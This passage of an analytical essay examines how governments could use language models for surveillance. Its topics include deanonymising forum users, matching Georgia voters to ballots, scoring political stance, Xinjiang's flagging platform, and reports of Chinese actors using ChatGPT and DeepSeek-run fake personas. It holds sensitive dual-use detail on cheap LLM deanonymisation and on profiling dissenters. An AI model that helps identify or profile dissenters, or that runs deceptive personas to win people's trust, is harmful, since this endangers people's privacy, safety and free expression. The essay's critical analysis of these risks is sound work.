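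The police in the Novak example needed phone data, but Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could identify people mainly from what they had written. To avoid exposing anonymous users, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave a description of each user to a language model that could search the web on its own. The model named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

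A second experiment took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set so that 99% of its matches were correct, the system found 45% of the owners, compared with 0.1% for an older statistical method. In a third experiment, the researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later part, at least a year apart, and mixed the later parts in among 10,000 candidates. The system matched the two parts for about a third of the users at the same accuracy.

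Success depended heavily on how much people had written. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two different groups, the system matched 3% of those who had mentioned one film in both and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of its matches correct. In the LinkedIn experiment, the share of people matched at that accuracy fell only from 68% among 1,000 candidates to 55% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to 27% among 100 million, but that is about a thousand times the largest number of candidates they tested.

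These rates are probably too high for dissidents. People who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide and may reveal more than someone who fears arrest. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than two accounts that a person deliberately keeps apart do. The models may have seen some of the posts in training, but results improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorization does not fully explain the rates.

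The test closest to real conditions used interviews with scientists, which the AI company Anthropic had published in partly redacted form. The agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists. The researchers judged 9 of those names correct but could not confirm them with certainty.

Even a much lower success rate would matter at this price. A government could examine a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million, whereas the Stasi might have several people spend weeks on one teacher. The government would also misidentify many people. If 10% of the names on a list of 100,000 were wrong, the list would include 10,000 people who did not write the posts. Lermen and colleagues mention surveillance of dissidents as a possible use, but their experiments show only that it is feasible.

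*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026), a journalist's warning about American surveillance, describes how a single login can expose an anonymous user. Someone who once used an anonymous X account to sign in to a delivery service has created a commercial record that can tie the account to a name and perhaps a home address. A government with that record may not need to analyse the person's writing to identify them, so writing carefully would not protect them.

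### Published votes in Georgia

In August 2026, Springer's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* described how published records could undermine the secret ballot in the US state of Georgia. Springer, a Princeton University researcher with no background in security, used $20 worth of AI tools and a flaw that other researchers had disclosed in 2022.

Georgia releases an anonymous record of every ballot on request so that outsiders can verify its election results. Its scanners are supposed to scramble the order of these records, but a flaw lets anyone who knows about it undo the scrambling. Springer examined 139 counties and says that in 114 of them he recovered the order in which 1.52 million ballots were cast in the May 2026 primary, or 98.9% of the in-person ballots in those 114 counties.

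The ordered list of ballots contains no names, so Springer compared it with the public list of early voters. He found that about 1% of the early in-person voters he analysed had only one possible ballot. Such a voter might be the only Democrat from a precinct who voted that day. To match more voters, he obtained check-in records and scanner logs for two places. In Heard County, he says, the agent matched most of the 650 early voters to a specific ballot and placed the rest within a single swap. He reports similar results for 1,860 early voters at a busy voting centre in Cherokee County.

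Nobody has verified those matches, which would require asking voters how they voted. A commenter on Springer's post objected that people do not necessarily scan their ballots in the order they check in, and that one voter who leaves without scanning would shift every later match by one place. This objection is serious for the matches based on check-in times but weaker for the 1%, which do not depend on voters' order in the queue. Springer also writes that he can determine every voter's exact ballot in some counties, but his results for Heard County do not support so strong a claim.

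Georgia officials also dispute how certain the matches are. Gabriel Sterling of the secretary of state's office said that matching voters to ballots still involves "a fair amount of guessing", according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weaknesses in system* (2026). In July the office told counties to remove some of the data Springer had used, which Sterling said should make the matching impossible. A software patch would cost about $15 million, but nobody funded it, and the office said it was too late to install one before the November elections. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone else had tried to exploit the flaw for harmful purposes. By October the state had begun redacting the ballot records, according to International Business Times' *AI Could Link Georgia Voters To Their Ballots* (2026).

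Redaction protects future releases but not files people have already downloaded. If Springer's method works even for a minority of voters, someone who kept those files could use them years later, under a different government.

### What governments have joined so far

American police can follow cars across much of the country through networks of number-plate cameras. The best-known network belongs to Flock Safety. Epstein (2026), in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State*, writes for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, that Flock gives police around the country access to drivers' locations and that federal agencies often benefit from what local police collect. Ball links to a news report that police used Flock to track a man across state lines as a pretext for searching his car for cannabis, which is a documented misuse but not a political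 one. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the system can track dissenters, which is a claim about what the system can do.

Federal agencies also buy commercial data, including phone locations, often without the warrant they would need to demand similar records from a phone company. Epstein describes how the companies Palantir and Babel Street combine public and private data for the government. The immigration enforcement agency ICE uses a Palantir app called ELITE. According to 404 Media reporting that Epstein quotes, the app maps possible deportation targets, opens a file on each person and gives a "confidence score" for their current address. The address is a probabilistic match, so an officer who ignores the score may go to the wrong home.

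Epstein calls the result a digital police state. He gives stronger evidence that data has been joined and used against immigrants than that the government already tracks its critics in general. Ball presents a fully automated crackdown on protest as a hypothetical, but he argues that every component exists and that only policy and budgets prevent it.

Moscow has gone further in linking its systems, according to Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance*. The article draws on a book by the journalist Andrei Zakharov, who writes that the city has collected comprehensive data on its residents since at least 2014 and uses AI to combine information from different agencies in one database. In 2023, more than 220,000 video devices fed a single storage and processing centre. Police have used the footage to identify protesters and make arrests.

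The rest of Russia is harder to judge. Global Voices reports that police also used surveillance footage to identify a pensioner who wrote "No to War" on buildings in Astrakhan, more than a thousand kilometres from Moscow. This shows that cameras helped police in another city, but they could have done so without a national database. Global Voices also claims that anyone's address can now be found from their face, but the cases it presents don't establish this, and it describes cameras, biometric records and internet monitoring in authoritarian states as "gradually merging".

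### What resists collection

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so inspecting internet traffic doesn't reveal what people write. It can usually still show which service they use and when. Encryption also doesn't protect messages if police seize an unlocked phone or somebody in the group passes them on. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that gain the trust of protest organisers and enter their encrypted chats. If that worked, software would take over winning people's confidence, which seemed the hardest part of an informer's job to automate.

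Paying in cash leaves no payment record in the buyer's name, but a camera may still film the buyer at the till. A mask hides much of the face, but software may match the part that remains visible, and a phone in the wearer's pocket can reveal their location. Leaving the phone at home avoids that but makes a protest harder to coordinate. These defences work best when many people use them for ordinary reasons, because the only person using them may stand out.

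Poor administration has also protected people. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Ball that individual rights now survive through "the good fortune of incompetence". Ball, who reported on the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, recalls that the National Security Agency gathered more data than it could analyse. When Congress asked for results, the agency could show only that the programme had caught one donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group.

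AI weakens the protection that messy records give people, because a language model can read badly formatted files and match different spellings of a name. It helps much less when a register is years out of date, an agency refuses to share its files, or nobody recorded the conversation.

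## Reading political opinions with language models

A government that has someone's messages still has to work out what that person thinks. Stasi officers did this by reading them. Programmers have since automated more and more of the work, and the latest software can often recognize irony.

### From keyword lists to language models

Suppose a city has had power cuts all week and a resident posts, "Thank you, Governor, for another lovely evening by candlelight."

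The oldest method uses software to search posts for a list of keywords that officials consider suspicious, such as "strike" or "resign". This resident's post contains none of them, so the software ignores it. If an official adds "candlelight" to the list, the software will flag the post, but it will also flag restaurant advertisements for candlelight dinners.

Sentiment analysis estimates whether a text expresses good or bad feelings. The simplest version gives each word a score and adds up the scores. If "thank" counts for 2, "lovely" for 3 and every other word for 0, a post that uses each of those two words once scores 5, and its author looks happy. Even a correct score doesn't show what the feeling is about. "I'm heartbroken that they arrested her" expresses a bad feeling, but the writer is on the arrested woman's side.

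Stance detection has the narrower aim of determining whether a text supports or opposes a particular person, policy or group. In the traditional version, people label thousands of posts as for or against the governor, and a program learns which phrases go with each label. Most people who thank the governor probably mean it, so the program is likely to count this post as support.

A language model can do the same job from a written instruction, with few labelled examples or none. It has been trained on an enormous amount of text, including complaints, so it may detect that thanking a governor for candlelight is unusual. If the instruction mentions the power cuts, the model will probably classify the post as sarcastic criticism. Without that information, it could reasonably interpret the post as sincere thanks for a street festival.

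*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gives the example of a user who tells a model to flag any criticism of the government in a text, and warns that this could make dissenters easier to identify.

### How accurately models place political texts

*Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging* (Le Mens and Gallego, 2023) tested how well language models judge the political leaning of a text. Le Mens and Gallego gave each model tweets by members of the US Congress and asked it to score each tweet from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or to answer "NA" if the tweet had no political content. All the tweets were posted after GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 could not have memorised them. They also paid 597 people to rate the same 900 tweets, with about 20 people rating each tweet.

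The best models' scores correlated with the average human rating at above 0.90, where 1 would be perfect. On a single tweet, these models' scores were about as accurate as the average rating from four or more people.

Le Mens and Gallego then placed 98 senators by averaging the scores of 100 tweets from each, and compared the results with the senators' votes. This is a harder test because it checks the model against what people did instead of what other readers thought. The best models again matched closely. They also did well on 36 speeches from a European Parliament debate about subsidies, delivered in ten languages, although some models' accuracy varied by language. Those are all European languages with plenty of written text for models to learn from, so a government watching a minority whose language rarely appears online should expect more mistakes.

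The correlations partly reflect how easy it is to tell a Democrat from a Republican. Even the human raters' average ratings were less reliable within a party, at 0.80 for Democrats' tweets alone compared with 0.92 for all the tweets. Politicians also want readers to know where they stand, while a frightened citizen may want to hide it. The study is therefore good evidence that models can read openly stated opinions, but weak evidence that they can read irony or coded language. The models it tested were the best available in May 2024, so a government using newer ones can probably expect at least this accuracy on similar texts.

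Models can also guess personal characteristics from posts that have nothing to do with politics, a practice called trait inference. Someone who mentions a night shift at the rail yard, a religious fast and a grandchild's exam gives clues to their job, faith and age. Lermen and colleagues were able to name forum users from their comments, which suggests how much such details reveal. But a trait is only indirect evidence of an opinion. If 70% of rail workers oppose the government, software that marks every rail worker as an opponent will be wrong about 30% of them, however well it recognises rail workers.

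### Why the public mood is easier to measure than one person's opinion

A model that makes many mistakes about individuals can still measure public opinion well. Suppose 30% of a city's million adults oppose the government, and every adult writes one honest post about it. A model that recognises 90% of the opponents but mistakes 10% of the supporters for opponents would count 270,000 real opponents and 70,000 supporters as opposed, giving an estimate of 34%.

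The government can correct that figure. If its staff read a random sample of posts and find out how often the software errs, they can recover the true share p from the reported share q:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

Here h is the share of opponents the software recognises and f is the share of supporters it mistakes for opponents. The formula gives (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.30, the correct share of opponents. But it can't identify which 70,000 of the 340,000 people on the list are supporters. An official who uses the list to decide whether a particular woman opposes the government is relying on one where about one name in five is wrong.

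Reading more of her posts helps if the model's mistakes are random. Suppose its score for a single post is typically off by 20 points out of 100, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The average of 100 posts will then be off by only about 2 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, which is why averaging worked for the senators.

Errors about one person are often alike. A model that misreads a woman's humour may do so in a hundred posts, and if her brother uses the same account, more posts will only increase the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Across a city, these errors partly cancel out, because some make people look more hostile to the government and others make them look more loyal. They don't cancel out when everyone has the same reason to slant their posts in one direction, as people who fear their government do.

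### What it costs to read everything

Suppose 100 million people send 20 messages a day each, for a total of 2 billion. At 10 seconds per message, about 694,000 people would have to work eight-hour days without a break to read them all. If the Stasi had employed the same share of a population of 100 million as it did in East Germany, it would have had about 570,000 full-time employees for all its work.

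Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At 50 tokens per message, the day's messages come to 100 billion tokens. If the government can process a million tokens for $0.10, reading all the messages costs $10,000 a day. Instructions like those Le Mens and Gallego wrote might add 100 tokens per message, which would raise the daily cost to $30,000.

The cost of scoring messages depends heavily on the price per token. Le Mens and Gallego spent $1.50 to score their 900 tweets with GPT-4, the most expensive model they used. At that rate, scoring a day's 2 billion messages would cost $3.3 million. They paid human raters £1,626 for about 20 ratings per tweet. Four ratings per tweet would have roughly matched the best models and cost about £325, still more than 200 times what they spent on GPT-4.

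Sania and colleagues write that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. The Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, says it is unclear whether AI has significantly reduced what China spends on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security. Law cites a Taiwanese estimate that this spending was 1,331.7 billion yuan ($198.5 billion) in 2019, more than China's official military budget. Even at $30,000 a day for every 100 million people, using language models to read the messages of 1.4 billion people would cost about $150 million a year, less than a tenth of 1% of that sum. Both claims can be right, because language models let a government read messages on a scale it could never have afforded before but hardly reduce the cost of the police and officials who act on the results.

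The software may even create work for human reviewers. If it passes 1% of the 2 billion messages to a human who spends a minute on each, the government needs about 42,000 people to check them. The government can hire those people, look at fewer messages or let the software decide alone. According to Law, Chinese censors still use AI for the first scan and human reviewers for the final judgment, particularly in ambiguous cases.

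### What governments and contractors have tried to build

China's big social platforms, including WeChat, Weibo and Douyin, adopted automated censorship because their users wrote more than human reviewers could handle. Private companies also sell officials a service usually called public-opinion monitoring. Some of the clearest evidence about this business comes from people who were caught using ChatGPT to help with it.

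OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned. Their operators used ChatGPT to write what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool would collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, look for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations, and pass what it found to the Chinese authorities. The operators also used ChatGPT to proofread claims that such findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

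Another account in the group used ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to belong to the tool. The model named most often in that code was a small version of Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. OpenAI could refuse to help and ban the accounts, but neither would stop a model that runs on someone else's computer.

The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025) presented the case as evidence that a Chinese security operation had built such a tool. It quoted OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo, who said the tool was the first of its kind the company had uncovered. In its own, more cautious account, OpenAI said it could not verify the sales pitches and did not know whether anyone had used the code.

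Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* reports that users later made similar requests, asking for help with promotional materials and plans for a social media "probe", allegedly for a government client. The probe would look for political, ethnic and religious content.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users who wrote like members of China's public security system. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks posed by public opinion on protests, petitioners, police incidents and crowds in Shanghai. They also wanted a concept for a system to collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", the police term for people on watch lists, download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT gave them about 500 words of general advice on storing data but did not suggest ways to collect it.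 The report also mentions an earlier case in which Chinese government entities wanted help drafting a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people classed as high-risk and connected with Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

These cases are good evidence of what officials and contractors want, but much weaker evidence of what works, because most are plans and sales talk. They are also a skewed sample, since OpenAI can only catch people who use its products. OpenAI notes that Chinese planning for such operations favours Chinese models running on local machines, where no American company would see the activity.

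Leaked files from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a more ambitious project, in which the company gathered millions of data points from social media, built psychological profiles from them, and used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run fake personas that could win a target's trust. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University studied the 399 pages, which the university has published as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the files list dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, at least 117 Republican members of Congress and thousands of right-wing influencers.

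GoLaxy denied the account when The New York Times asked about it, although sections of its website began to disappear after the newspaper contacted it. The dossiers may also be inaccurate. These targets were unusually easy to profile because politicians and influencers publish their opinions under their own names. The files describe a system for persuading people, but a government could use the same kind of profile to decide whom to question.

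### When frightened people supply the data

All these systems depend on people writing what they think. In a dictatorship, many people hide their views because they fear punishment. The political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts call the result the authoritarian data problem. It affects software in two ways, and better AI helps with only one of them.

Censorship of the text used to train software affects what the software learns. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two programs that had learned the meanings of Chinese words from the words around them. One was trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia under Chinese censorship, and the other on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two associated very different adjectives with concepts such as democracy, freedom and collective action.

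Yang later tested how this affects censorship. Farrell (2023) describes the experiment in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and used a real Chinese company's model to score how politically sensitive they were. Training on more Weibo posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter improved it significantly, because they contained criticism that people avoided on Weibo. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang adds that accuracy fell as repression increased, most of all during political crises. In a crisis, people start saying things they did not dare to say before, so the model has few examples to learn from.

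Yang and Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that democracies unintentionally supply repressive governments with useful data. Law thinks this data is of limited use because people on Weibo use puns and code words that hardly appear on Western platforms. He cites simulations in which foreign data did not fully fill the gap. He advises Chinese dissidents abroad to write plainly so that censors can't learn the code from them.

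Modern language models have probably made this first problem smaller. Yang's experiment concerned software trained to recognise sensitive posts, whereas a general model, such as the Llama model in the "Peer Review" code, has been trained on large amounts of uncensored text from many countries before any censor uses it. It will still miss new code words for a while. Law writes that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read", and points to the Chinese protesters who held up blank sheets of paper in 2022. That is true of a keyword list, but an official can tell a language model what the blank paper means in one sentence. The protesters gained time, which may be enough in a fast-moving protest.

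The second problem is that even software that reads every post correctly can only measure the opinions people write down. Suppose 60 of a city's 100 people oppose the government. If 5% of the opponents dare to post criticism and 30% of the 40 supporters post praise, there are 3 critical posts and 12 friendly ones, so 20% of the posts are critical. The police then make some arrests, and the share of opponents who post criticism drops to 1%. About 5% of the posts are now critical, so measured opposition has fallen by about three-quarters, although the number of opponents hasn't changed.

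Correcting this would require knowing how many opponents keep quiet, which is what the government is trying to find out. The government's own propaganda adds to the error. Authoritarian governments pay for bots and for people who pose as ordinary citizens and repeat official views, as Yang (2024) points out in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, so an official measuring public opinion may be counting posts that another department paid for.

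Such mistakes can reinforce each other. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that machine learning may mislead autocrats by confirming what they already believe. Leaders decide what counts as a threat, the software finds examples of it, and the results seem to prove the leaders right. The same can happen in a democracy, but critics there have a better chance of exposing the error. Officials who adjust figures to please their superiors add to the distortion. Farrell later described the essay's boldest arguments as "plausibility claims", and he considers Yang's experiment better evidence.

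Another objection, from a commenter on Farrell's article, is that China's Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially good data on what people think, so perhaps it doesn't need any. East Germany supports part of this objection, because its leaders survived the revolt of 1953 with much poorer information than they had when they fell in 1989.

### Whether private messages and behaviour give people away

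One reply to Yang and Roberts is that a government doesn't have to rely on public posts. It may also be able to read people's private messages to their friends, where they are more honest.

Chinese censors reach private messages. In September 2025, a microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a man who joked about Xi and "immortality" to a colleague on WeChat. The message appeared on his computer but vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tried the same phrase and found that WeChat blocked it. These accounts come from only two people, and a simple keyword list could have blocked the messages, but they show that software was checking private conversations.

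It also exposes the method's weakness, because the man noticed and told others on X. Every time a government blocks a private message or arrests someone over one, people learn that it reads their messages, and they become as guarded in private as they are in public. Some will move to encrypted apps or talk in person. A ruler who only wanted to measure public opinion could read everyone's messages without acting on them and keep an honest source for years, but one who punishes people for what they write will gradually lose it.

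A ruler may accept knowing less about people who no longer dare to complain even to friends, because they also find it much harder to organise against him.

Behaviour is harder to fake than speech. A person may praise the government online while moving her savings abroad, applying to emigrate and visiting the family of a political prisoner. Such actions can be an excellent measure of public discontent, as when East Germans fled through Hungary in 1989. But they are ambiguous evidence of one person's views, because people also emigrate for work, and those who visit a prisoner's family may be relatives.

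In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that behaviour stops being informative once the authorities rely on it. They apply Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the police watch for certain words, journeys or friendships, people learn to avoid them, and a model trained on past behaviour gets worse at predicting what people do now. Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that more powerful AI can't remove the problem.

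They are probably right that it never disappears, but some signals are much harder to hide than others. People can easily invent a new code word, but few would accept the hardship of living without a phone, a bank account or a regular address to hide an opinion they have never acted on. A government that combines many ordinary records can therefore learn things about quiet opponents that it would never learn from their posts. However, it will be uncertain what the records mean, and a language model's fluent explanation of someone's behaviour may make that uncertainty harder for an official to see.

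## Flagging individuals and forecasting protests

A government can use these records to predict which people are likely to organise against it, or where and when protests will break out. A protest forecast can help police decide how many officers to send to a city on a given day, but it doesn't identify anyone. Police can use predictions about individuals to choose whom to question, possibly before those people have done anything.

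### How a risk score works

A risk score is a number used to rank people by how likely they seem to have some trait, such as being a protest organiser. In the simplest version, officials decide which facts count and how much. Suppose they give 3 points to anyone whose phone was near a banned protest, 2 to anyone who has called a person on a watch list, and 2 to anyone who uses an app that hides their internet traffic. An organiser who took his phone to the protest and called a friend on the list would score 5, and so would a waitress who was working nearby and has called a cousin on the list.

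Software can also learn the points from past cases, much as a stance detection program learns from labelled posts. It may find patterns that no official would have thought of. But it learns to find people like those the police labelled as organisers, even if the labels were wrong.

Either way, the police have to set a decision threshold, as they do in a face search. With a threshold of 5, they look at the organiser and the waitress. They miss a more careful organiser, who used the app and called a listed friend but left his phone at home, so he scores only 4 and is a false negative. A threshold of 4 would flag him, but it would also flag everyone who uses the app to watch foreign films and phones a listed relative. Those people, like the waitress, are false positives.

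### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very good test for a rare trait produces mostly false positives. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 1,000 organise protests. The base rate, the share of people who have the trait, is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that a test based on phone records flags 99% of the organisers and only 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 organisers and 99,990 other people, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people flagged would be organisers.

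If b is the base rate, c is the share of organisers the test catches and f is the share of other people it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

The government could raise the threshold, or keep it where it is and run everyone on the list through a separate test, such as one based on their messages.

| Method | Organisers flagged | Other people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
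|---|---|---|---|
| Phone test that catches 99% and wrongly flags 1% | 990 | 99,990 | just under 1% |
| Stricter phone test that catches 80% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | about 7% |
| Original phone test, then an independent message test that catches 90% and wrongly flags 1% | 891 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

The stricter threshold makes the list more than seven times as reliable, but misses 200 organisers instead of 10. Adding the message test works much better, because it clears 99% of the innocent people the phone test flagged.

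That result assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, which they rarely do. A reporter who covers protests often has her phone near them and sends many messages about them, so both tests flag her for the same reason. If the message test wrongly flags 20% of the innocent people on the list instead of 1%, about 20,000 of them remain and only 4% of the flags are right. A human check may not be independent either, because an officer who knows the software has flagged someone may read an ambiguous message as confirmation. In the earlier example of Anna Novak, results from several systems seemed to corroborate each other, but they all relied on one phone number.

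Real police forces wouldn't know these percentages, because measuring how many organisers a test misses requires a complete list of organisers, which would make the test unnecessary.

### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The best-documented system for flagging people is in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities detained many of them in camps for "political education". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* cites credible estimates of up to a million people in the camps. Officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which pools data about residents and sends out the names of people to investigate.

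Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app that connects officials to the platform and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineer it. Because they had no password or access to the central system, their analysis shows what officials had to look for and report but does not fully explain how the platform selected people.

The platform gathered data on everyone in the region. It flagged people for officials to investigate if they used an unusual amount of electricity, bought petrol for a car registered to someone else, stayed abroad too long or had a phone that dropped off the network. The app listed 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. Officials could also investigate people because of their relatives, for example if a relative had opened a new phone account.

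Much of this seems to have worked through simple "if a, then b" rules, which would make it less sophisticated than the Chinese authorities claimed and some outsiders believed. The app relied on officials to judge the people it flagged, so James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, was at least partly wrong when he told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists that the platform substituted artificial intelligence for human judgment. The central system may have used more advanced methods, but nobody outside has been able to check.

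After an alert, a local official visited the person or their family, asked a set of questions and chose an explanation from a menu. For high electricity use, the choices included renovation, new appliances and being a farmer. The official then noted whether the police should investigate further. At checkpoints, the app could give officers instructions to collect information about someone, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. Human Rights Watch found no sign that prosecutors or courts took part in decisions to send people to the camps, although China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest.

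The Xinjiang Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) reports that in one week of June 2017 the platform sent local authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of these people (64%) to "education and training", detained 706 on criminal grounds and put 2,096 under preventive surveillance. They could not detain another 5,508 for the time being. Some had moved away, and others had died, but somebody else was still using their documents.

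Those four groups leave only 419 people unaccounted for, so the checks could have cleared very few people. The exact figures are uncertain because the regional totals in the English translation add up to 200 more than the overall total. China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but ICIJ had linguists and other experts examine them, and Mulvenon judged them authentic.

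Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analyses another leak, a spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture that gives the reasons for detaining more than 2,000 people whom the platform had apparently flagged. Most had attracted attention through their communications or relationships, or by travelling or staying with someone the authorities considered suspicious. One woman had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when Human Rights Watch rang it. Officials detained a man partly because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and others for being untrustworthy and "born after the 1980s".

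Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions. Roughly four in five of those detainees were on the list because of a relative, and the authorities accused none of them of committing or plotting violence. The spreadsheet covers only detainees, so it can't show how many other people the platform flagged. But it does show that the authorities were looking for much more than organised opposition and treated ordinary religious practice as a sign of disloyalty.

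A local official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch how the checks changed. At first he and his colleagues arrested people for spreading terrorist videos, funding a banned group or rioting. Then they received arrest quotas and "began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accused them of extremism. Later they were exhausted and rarely marked anyone as suspicious. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they asked whether he had just been working in his fields and, if he said yes, reported that everything was fine. This is one person's account, but it suggests that whether a flagged person was sent to a camp depended heavily on what officials' superiors wanted and how tired the officials were.

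Surveillance continued after people were released. One man told Human Rights Watch that a week after he left a police detention centre, an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police advised him to stay away from public places and said they updated the list every day. The authorities also checked the data when people applied for police jobs or poverty relief, and in one county they used it to choose politically reliable people for factory work elsewhere in China.

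### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that such errors limit what rulers can do with prediction. If the threshold for flagging someone is low, the police punish many innocent people and provoke a backlash, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that it makes governments swing from one error to the other, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Local officials, whose superiors judge them on stability, tighten controls around politically sensitive moments. When the public reacts, the leadership abruptly loosens the controls and tries to repair the damage with propaganda.

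The main example is China's response to Covid-19. An app gave each person a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Some people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest over their frozen savings.

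That November, after nearly three years of harsh restrictions, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and some made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which expressed dissent without using a forbidden word. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules so far. It also suppressed the memory of the protests and punished some of the protesters.

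The episode shows that rigid digital controls can anger people and that even a powerful government may retreat. It is weaker evidence about software designed to identify dissenters. The health codes were supposed to measure infection risk, and the lockdowns also confined people who had not been misclassified by any software. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain as reasons for the retreat. The officials in Henan deliberately used the codes to stop people they had already singled out, so those restrictions did not result from a badly set threshold.

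A ruler may also not mind punishing innocent people. Suppose that leaving an organiser free costs him M, and that punishing an innocent person costs him F in police time, lost work and public anger. If p is the share of flags that are right, punishing everyone on the list benefits him when:

pM > (1 − p)F

The phone test flags 101 innocent people for every organiser, so this holds for it if M is more than 101 times F. A ruler who thinks one organiser could start a revolution may well believe that M is that much larger than F. He may even see some benefit in punishing the innocent. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness of investigations in Xinjiang was deliberate, because people who don't know what is safe stay afraid.

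Xinjiang is strong evidence for this objection, because the authorities there detained enormous numbers of people for lawful behaviour and built more camps when they ran out of room. But they did not treat everyone alike. The Xinjiang Party Committee complained that public officials and university students were "difficult to handle". It told local authorities that if a check on an official found no problem, he could settle the matter with his employer and sign a guarantee, and that students should receive criticism and guidance unless they had further problems. The state needed its officials, so detaining them by mistake did it more harm than detaining other people by mistake.

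The lockdown protesters were also harder to punish on that scale, because much of the country shared their grievance. The calibration dilemma therefore seems to restrain a ruler mainly when the people he might wrongly punish are useful to him or have many sympathisers. It gives an isolated minority much less protection.

Police can also check a list before they act on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that authorities who face thousands of false alarms must either ignore them or waste scarce resources chasing them. But the phone test's list contains 99% of the organisers and only about 1% of the population. If an officer spent two hours on each of the 100,980 people on the list, the work would take about 100 officers one year. A language model could do a first check for much less. It would cost between $100,000 and $400,000 at the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues spent on identifying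 forum users.

A list that is wrong 99% of the time can still be very useful to a police force, as long as the people checking it gather new evidence and are honest. In Xinjiang, the people doing the checks had strong reasons to be dishonest. They confirmed baseless suspicions to meet quotas, and when they were exhausted they dismissed suspicions without investigating.

### Geedge Networks and what better models could change

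Geedge Networks, the Chinese seller of equipment for inspecting internet traffic, has tried to go beyond simple rules. The Vanderbilt researchers who had studied the GoLaxy files also analysed about 100,000 internal Geedge documents that appeared online in September 2025. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes plans to combine each citizen's internet traffic, location history and social contacts in a single profile. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could use such data to profile "harmful" people and predict what they would do next, and with whom. According to NDTV Profit's summary of The New York Times' report on the documents, employees discussed using AI to "identify their intent".

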